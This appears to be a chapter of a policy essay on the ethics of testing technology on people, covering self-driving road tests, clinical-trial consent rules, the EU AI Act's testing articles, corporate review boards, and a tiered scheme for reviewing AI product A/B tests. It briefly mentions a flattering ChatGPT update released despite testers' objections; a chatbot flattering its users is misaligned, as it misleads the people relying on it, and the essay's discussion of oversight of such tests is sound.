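In 2018, 36,560 people died on American roads, and human error contributed to most of the crashes, according to Senate testimony by the NTSB. Software does not get drunk or fall asleep. In 2017, RAND researchers estimated that releasing automated cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands over several decades. But this argument applies to cars that are already somewhat safer than human drivers, so it does not justify exposing bystanders to extra danger.

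Some people would go further and accept more dangerous cars during the test, and doing so could save lives overall. If 1,000 test cars each drove 50,000 miles a year and were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 1.2 people a year instead of 0.6. If the test made a technology that prevents a tenth of all road deaths available a month sooner, it would save about 300 lives.

That calculation assumes that the test is necessary and that it succeeds. Uber could have learned on a closed track to expect people outside crosswalks. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, so neither company's service produced the safer roads that were supposed to justify the danger. The benefits are also uncertain and go mostly to people other than those put at risk, and the particular people who died were not asked. Someone may reasonably accept a risk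 for her own future safety, but a company has less right to accept it for her.

A common defence of these tests is that nobody consents to sharing the road with learner drivers either. Society lets learners practise because everyone has to learn, and because an instructor or parent sits beside them and they must pass a test before driving alone. A company's software can meet similar conditions, as Waymo's largely has. But one reason to demand more evidence from companies than from learners is that a fault in a software update may reach thousands of cars overnight, while a learner's bad habit affects one car.

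Compensation is easier to justify than giving every pedestrian a veto. If the public gains from testing, those who profit from it should pay the people it injures, without making them prove who was at fault. Benavides Leon's family waited more than six years for a verdict and is still in court. In the imaginary fleet, paying $10 million for every death would cost $12 million a year, or 24 cents a mile. A company that could not afford that would have a good reason to delay testing.

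Van de Poel's conditions for experimental technology call for giving people a say as well as compensation. A collective say need not be a veto over the technology. Austin's school district recorded Waymo's cars passing its buses and reported them, but Texas law prevents local governments from regulating automated vehicles. If the district had been able to keep the cars off bus routes during pick-up and drop-off until Waymo showed that its fix worked, it could have protected the children, though some rides would have been slower.

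## Could clinical-trial safeguards work at the scale of AI products?

A company that had to treat every software change like a new drug would hardly ever change anything. Google's 10,000 experiments a year came to about 40 every working day, and Cursor can replace its coding model every five hours. If a review board took three weeks over each change, the company would already have replaced the software under review.

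Delay is a stronger objection than cost. If five reviewers each spent an hour on every one of 10,000 experiments a year, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 28 full-time employees. A company with a billion users can afford that. It would have more trouble making every change wait for review, so the strength of the objection depends on how many changes would have to wait. In medicine, most studies wait far less than a drug trial does.

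### How medicine sorts its studies

The Common Rule treats studies differently according to their risk and exempts some from most of its requirements. The exemptions listed on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, include comparisons of ordinary teaching methods that are unlikely to harm students' learning. Pearson's test of encouraging messages would probably have qualified. Taste tests of wholesome food are also exempt, so the café that tries two menus would probably qualify too.

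Studies of brief, harmless activities, such as playing an online game, can be exempt from full review, but only if the participants are adults who agree in advance. If the researchers mislead participants about the purpose, the study loses its exemption unless the participants agreed beforehand to be misled. OkCupid could have recruited users on those terms by telling them that some match scores in a study might be false.

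Other low-risk studies get an expedited review by the board's chair or one experienced member. That reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one. Minor changes to an approved study can also get expedited review. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the board, which must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

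The provision on minor changes suggests how to deal with a company that updates its software every few hours. A board could approve a programme of changes once, including the measures the company will watch and the results that would make it stop. The FDA does something similar for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing future updates and how it will test them, then make those updates without a new application each time. Cursor could write such a plan for its autocomplete, but it would be harder to write one for a general chatbot, whose next version may behave in ways nobody anticipated.

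Clinical trials can also move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, British researchers began enrolling patients in RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, nine days after drafting the plan. They kept the consent form short and collected little data on each patient. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

### When researchers may leave out consent

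The usual rule is that researchers must ask. SACHRP's *Informed Consent and Waiver of Consent*, from a committee that advises HHS, calls consent the default for research that is not exempt, but notes that boards may waive it under specific conditions. The FDA long had no such waiver for low-risk trials. FDA rules added one in December 2023, after Congress allowed it. eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* lists what a board must find:

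1. The study involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anything else.
4. The waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will tell people about the study afterwards.

The second condition is harder to meet than companies might think. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its researchers that the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, and that difficulty in getting consent is not enough. The nuisance of asking a million users therefore doesn't satisfy the condition, and neither does James Fowler's argument that asking Facebook users would cost too much. His argument that people who knew about the voting experiment might behave differently is relevant, because such a change could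 affect the results.

Anthropic's forty-line limit on coding plans would have been a close case. The risk was probably minimal, and the company could have recorded results under codes instead of names. But it could have tested short plans on volunteers, so a board might reasonably have refused a waiver of consent. A board that granted one would probably have told Anthropic to inform the programmers afterwards.

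If researchers ask someone for broad permission to reuse her identifiable records and she refuses, a review board cannot waive consent for that reuse. Similarly, a chatbot company should not look for another justification for training on a user's chats after she has turned off training.

Emergency medicine has a different exception, because a patient with a severe head injury cannot consent. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows researchers to enrol such patients if their lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental one might help them directly. The researchers must first consult the communities the patients will come from and publish their plans and the risks. An independent committee monitors the data. If the researchers cannot reach anyone authorised to decide for the patient, they try to find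 a relative and ask whether the relative objects. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as possible and let her leave it, and they must publish the results.

Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* says that under this rule the community in essence "consents". That overstates the community's role, because the researchers must consult it but do not need its agreement, and the review board decides. Some trials have also given out bracelets that residents could wear to refuse in advance.

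This exception does not justify hidden tests on chatbot users, because the company could ask them for consent on screen. It fits road tests better, since a company cannot ask everyone its cars will pass. Even there, the comparison supports consultation and disclosure more than it supports the test itself. Emergency patients are already in danger and may benefit from the new treatment, whereas a road test exposes pedestrians to a new risk.

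Researchers sometimes assign whole hospitals to different treatments, because some practices cannot vary between patients in the same hospital. In a trial of more than 74,000 patients, published in 2013, Susan Huang and colleagues randomised 43 American hospitals to one of three ways of preventing infections in intensive care. Bathing every patient with antiseptic and treating their noses with an antibiotic ointment reduced bloodstream infections by 44%. A review board waived individual consent because all three methods were accepted practice and each hospital would have applied one of them to every patient anyway.

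A company could use this design for a coding tool by assigning whole firms to short or long plans. Colleagues would then see plans of the same length, and each firm's managers could decline to take part. The Ottawa Statement, a set of ethical guidelines for such trials, allows managers to give permission for their organisation to take part but not to consent on behalf of the people in it.

This design requires more people, because programmers in the same firm tend to resemble each other. If each firm has m programmers, and a share ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between firms, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people. With 1,000 programmers per firm and a ρ of 0.01, that is about 11 times.

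### Europe's consent rule for AI tests

EU law already requires consent for some live tests of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. To try an unfinished applicant-ranking program on real applicants before it goes on sale, a company must send a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit answer. The company must generally register the test, which can last six months and be extended for another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the program's decisions.

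Before the test begins, the company must get each applicant's informed consent. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires it to explain clearly and concisely the test's nature, aims, conditions and length, and any inconvenience it may cause. The company must also tell applicants that they can refuse or leave, how to ask it to reverse or ignore the program's decision, and whom to contact. It must date and document the consent and give each person a copy. Applicants can later withdraw without giving a reason and ask for the immediate deletion of their personal data, although withdrawing does not undo what the company has already done.

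The reasoning resembles the case for consent in medicine. *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that companies should be able to test such systems to develop them faster, but that the possible consequences for individuals call for guarantees, including consent.

The main exception is for law enforcement. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved and that their personal data are deleted afterwards. Outsiders would probably struggle to check these conditions, because the tests are listed only in a non-public part of the EU's register.

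The EU amended the Act in July 2026, separately from the data protection proposals that are still under negotiation. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in products with their own approval systems, such as motor vehicles. Countries that do so must adopt a framework that includes an agreed testing plan and informed consent from the test's "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. That definition plainly covers a volunteer passenger in a test car, but probably not a pedestrian the car passes.

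Articles 60 and 61 have applied since August 2, 2026. But the EU's amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The better reading may be that Article 60 already covers hiring software, because it refers directly to the Act's list of uses. But a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so the consent duty doesn't yet cover any system.

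The dispute has limited practical importance. Article 60 helps companies mainly by letting them test systems that do not yet meet the high-risk requirements. Until those requirements apply, a company can put an unfinished system on sale, and systems already on sale by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. The consent duty may therefore have little effect before the end of 2027.

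Even if fully applied, the EU AI Act's consent rule for testing would not protect most of the people in the earlier cases. A general chatbot that helps with family letters is not on the high-risk list. Article 60 covers tests before a system goes on the market, so it does not cover an A/B test of a product that people already use. It also does not cover training on their chats. If OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update in Europe now, Articles 60 and 61 would not require it to ask users for consent.

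### Review boards inside companies

Since the law leaves most live tests alone, some people have proposed that companies review them voluntarily. *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (Calo, 2013), a law professor's "thought experiment", suggests that a company set up a small committee with varied expertise to apply rules written beforehand. Most scholars of American privacy law think that giving notice and letting people choose has failed, but others point out that one much-criticised disclosure law did some good because it made financial firms take stock of what they did with data. Calo's idea was for the committee to produce the same effect deliberately.

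After the outcry over Facebook's experiment on emotions, Calo told a journalist, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, that the company would have been better off with the kind of review board he proposed, because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why someone approved the study. Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* introduces a paper by Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome that extends Calo's proposal more broadly to corporate data research.

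Facebook adopted a version of these safeguards. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced closer review of research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and on deeply personal subjects such as emotions. The rules covered internal work as well as studies for publication. In 2016 two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the review process. A manager trained in research ethics looked at each proposal first and could send difficult ones to a standing group of five employees, including experts in law and ethics.

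Five is also the minimum size of an American review board, but unlike those boards, Facebook's group did not have to include an outsider. Employees know the product better than an outside member would and can ask awkward questions early, but their bonuses or colleagues may depend on the launch. Because Facebook did not publish the group's decisions, nobody outside could tell whether it ever stopped anything.

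Review by an outside board doesn't guarantee that participants are protected. Many drug companies pay commercial boards to review their trials. In 2009, US government investigators sent three of these boards a plan to test a surgical gel that did not exist. Two rejected it as too dangerous, but the third approved it. A company that chooses and pays its own reviewers has an incentive to pick lenient ones, so a regulator or an industry body might need to assign them.

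The Common Rule also tells review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study finds. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a guide for medical researchers, warn that this may keep boards from considering harms that AI does to communities. They suggest that researchers describe the risks to society in advance, name the groups most likely to suffer and commit to reducing those risks. Suppose a company tests a more affectionate chatbot on consenting adults for a month and finds no harm. A conventional board might not ask how the chatbot would affect friendships if a hundred million people used it for years, though that question could be more important.

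AI laboratories already accept outside review for some research. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people who had agreed to take part, to test how ChatGPT's voice mode affected loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. MIT's ethics board approved it. Google DeepMind has its own ethics committee for studies with recruited participants.

AI labs disclose much less about tests on ordinary users. The release steps OpenAI has described include examining the model but not deciding whether people in the A/B test should know about it. The long safety reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models do not normally list the A/B tests, how many users were involved or who approved the tests. The engineer who ran the forty-line plan test also decided when to end it.

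A public log of tests would be a modest first step. A company could publish each test's purpose, size, measure and result after it ended, so competitors would learn nothing beforehand. A programmer who had spent a week wondering why her plans had shrunk could then look up the reason.

### A panel of volunteers

Asking for consent would be cheap if volunteers alone could supply enough data. Whether they can depends on how small an effect the company needs to detect. Suppose that p₁ is the rate of some problem under the old version and p₂ the rate under the new one. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about this many people in each group:

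n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, a company needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. The table applies the formula to a fairly common problem and a rare one.

| Rise the test should detect | People in each group | Both groups as a share of 1 billion users | Both groups as a share of 10 million users |
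|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.0% to 1.1% | About 160,000 | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | About 2.4 million | 0.5% | 47% |

If 1% of a billion users volunteered, the panel would have ten million members, enough for either test. Each member could also take part in several tests at once, as Bing users do. At the same rate, a company with ten million users would have only 100,000 volunteers, too few even to detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.1%. The largest companies, whose mistakes affect the most people, therefore have the least excuse for not asking users' consent.

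The calculation assumes that volunteers resemble everybody else, but they usually do not. UK Biobank, a British health study, invited about nine million people, and roughly 5.5% joined. The volunteers smoked less and were less often obese than the general population, and at ages 70 to 74 their death rate was about half as high. People who volunteer to try unfinished chatbots are likely to be enthusiasts who know what such software gets wrong.

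A volunteer panel could hide the harm the company is looking for if vulnerable people are less likely to join. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable to an update, which seriously harms 1 in 2,000 of them. Across all users, the update adds 1 case per 100,000 people to the 1 that would have happened anyway, so the test needs 2.4 million people in each group. If only 0.5% of volunteers are vulnerable, the update adds a quarter of a case per 100,000, and the test needs about 28 million people in each group. A panel of ten million would probably miss the harm.

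Random assignment within the panel ensures a fair comparison between the two versions among volunteers, but it cannot show how the update affects people outside the panel. The company could recruit more people from the missing groups, perhaps by paying them or working with patient groups, and study them separately. Consent makes this easier, because a volunteer can choose to tell the company that she has depression. If an update doubled the rate of some problem among depressed people from 1% to 2%, the company would need only about 2,300 of them in each group to detect it.

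Volunteers may also behave differently because they know the company is testing things on them. The effect should be small if they join a standing panel and, like patients in a drug trial, do not know which version they have.

A company that used a volunteer panel would then still need a staged release with careful monitoring to catch problems the volunteers missed. But the first people exposed to a risky change would have agreed to it.

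### Four levels of protection

A company could combine these tools by sorting its tests according to how much harm they might do, whether they deceive people, and whether they are likely to affect vulnerable people or bystanders. The scheme below borrows its structure from the Common Rule and its public log and opt-out setting from the debate over hidden tests.

| Level | When it applies | What the company does |
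|---|---|---|
| No notice | The change cannot plausibly affect what a user believes, decides or feels | Makes its ordinary quality checks |
| General notice | Any likely harm is minor, and the company deceives nobody | Says that it runs such tests, offers one setting to refuse them all, and logs each test afterwards |
| Opt-in | The change could leave users clearly worse off in something they rely on | Tests it on adult volunteers who know what might go wrong and can leave |
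| Full review | Serious harm is plausible, the test deceives people about something they will act on, or the risk falls on vulnerable people or bystanders | Gets an independent board's approval for the plan and stopping rules, and also asks everyone it can ask |

Testing a button colour normally requires no notice. But if a company is testing whether a bright "Accept" button gets more people to agree to training, it is looking for a way to influence a decision about their data. That test requires at least the general notice level, and companies should not test designs that work by hiding the alternative.

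General notice is enough for a test of shorter coding plans, because the likely harm is wasted time and a firm that depends on stable behaviour could refuse all such tests with one setting. The company would have to log the test, and a log would have addressed most of the complaints about the forty-line limit. If the company had reason to think that shorter plans would make programmers approve dangerous changes, for example to hospital software, it should recruit volunteers instead.

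A warmer persona for a companion chatbot needs full review. It may make people happier, but those who respond to it most strongly may be lonely or in crisis, and users' ratings cannot be trusted to reveal the harm. The board would want the trial to track outcomes such as how often people see their friends. It would also want a clinician who can be reached when a conversation turns dangerous and an independent committee that can stop the test. The first trial should exclude minors, and adults should join only by choice. OpenAI's trial with MIT shows that a company can recruit people for a study of this kind, although its 981 participants would be far too few to detect a rare harm.

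A driving update also needs full review, because the owner's agreement does not cover the cyclist in the next lane. Testing should start in shadow mode and on closed tracks, then move to trained drivers, and then to owners who volunteer. For everyone else on the road, the closest model is emergency research, which requires local consultation, public disclosure of the risks and results, and independent monitoring. Carmakers should need a government permit as well. They should be able to make urgent safety fixes, such as correcting a braking fault, without prior review and report them afterwards. The Common Rule already lets researchers change an approved study without prior review when they need to remove an immediate hazard.

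The scheme would delay few changes if most are trivial. If a company runs 10,000 tests a year, for example, 9,000 might need no notice, 900 general notice, 90 volunteers and 10 full review, which means waiting for a board. One person, spending about an hour on each, could check the sorting of the 1,000 tests above the lowest level in little more than half a working year. These invented proportions would have to be wrong by a large factor before review seriously slowed the company down.

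The greater danger is that a company puts a risky test in too low a level, as OpenAI might have done with its flattering update. The company should rank changes by what could go wrong, so that any change in how readily a chatbot agrees with people ranks above a change in its layout. If an expert tester objects, as some of OpenAI's did, the test should move up a level until somebody outside the product team has reviewed it.

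Outside auditors could check the rest by sampling. If 3% of the 9,000 "no notice" tests were in the wrong level, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. That would take an auditor a few days a year. Sampling would work only if the company had to keep the records and let the auditor choose which ones to read, and no law requires either for an ordinary chatbot.
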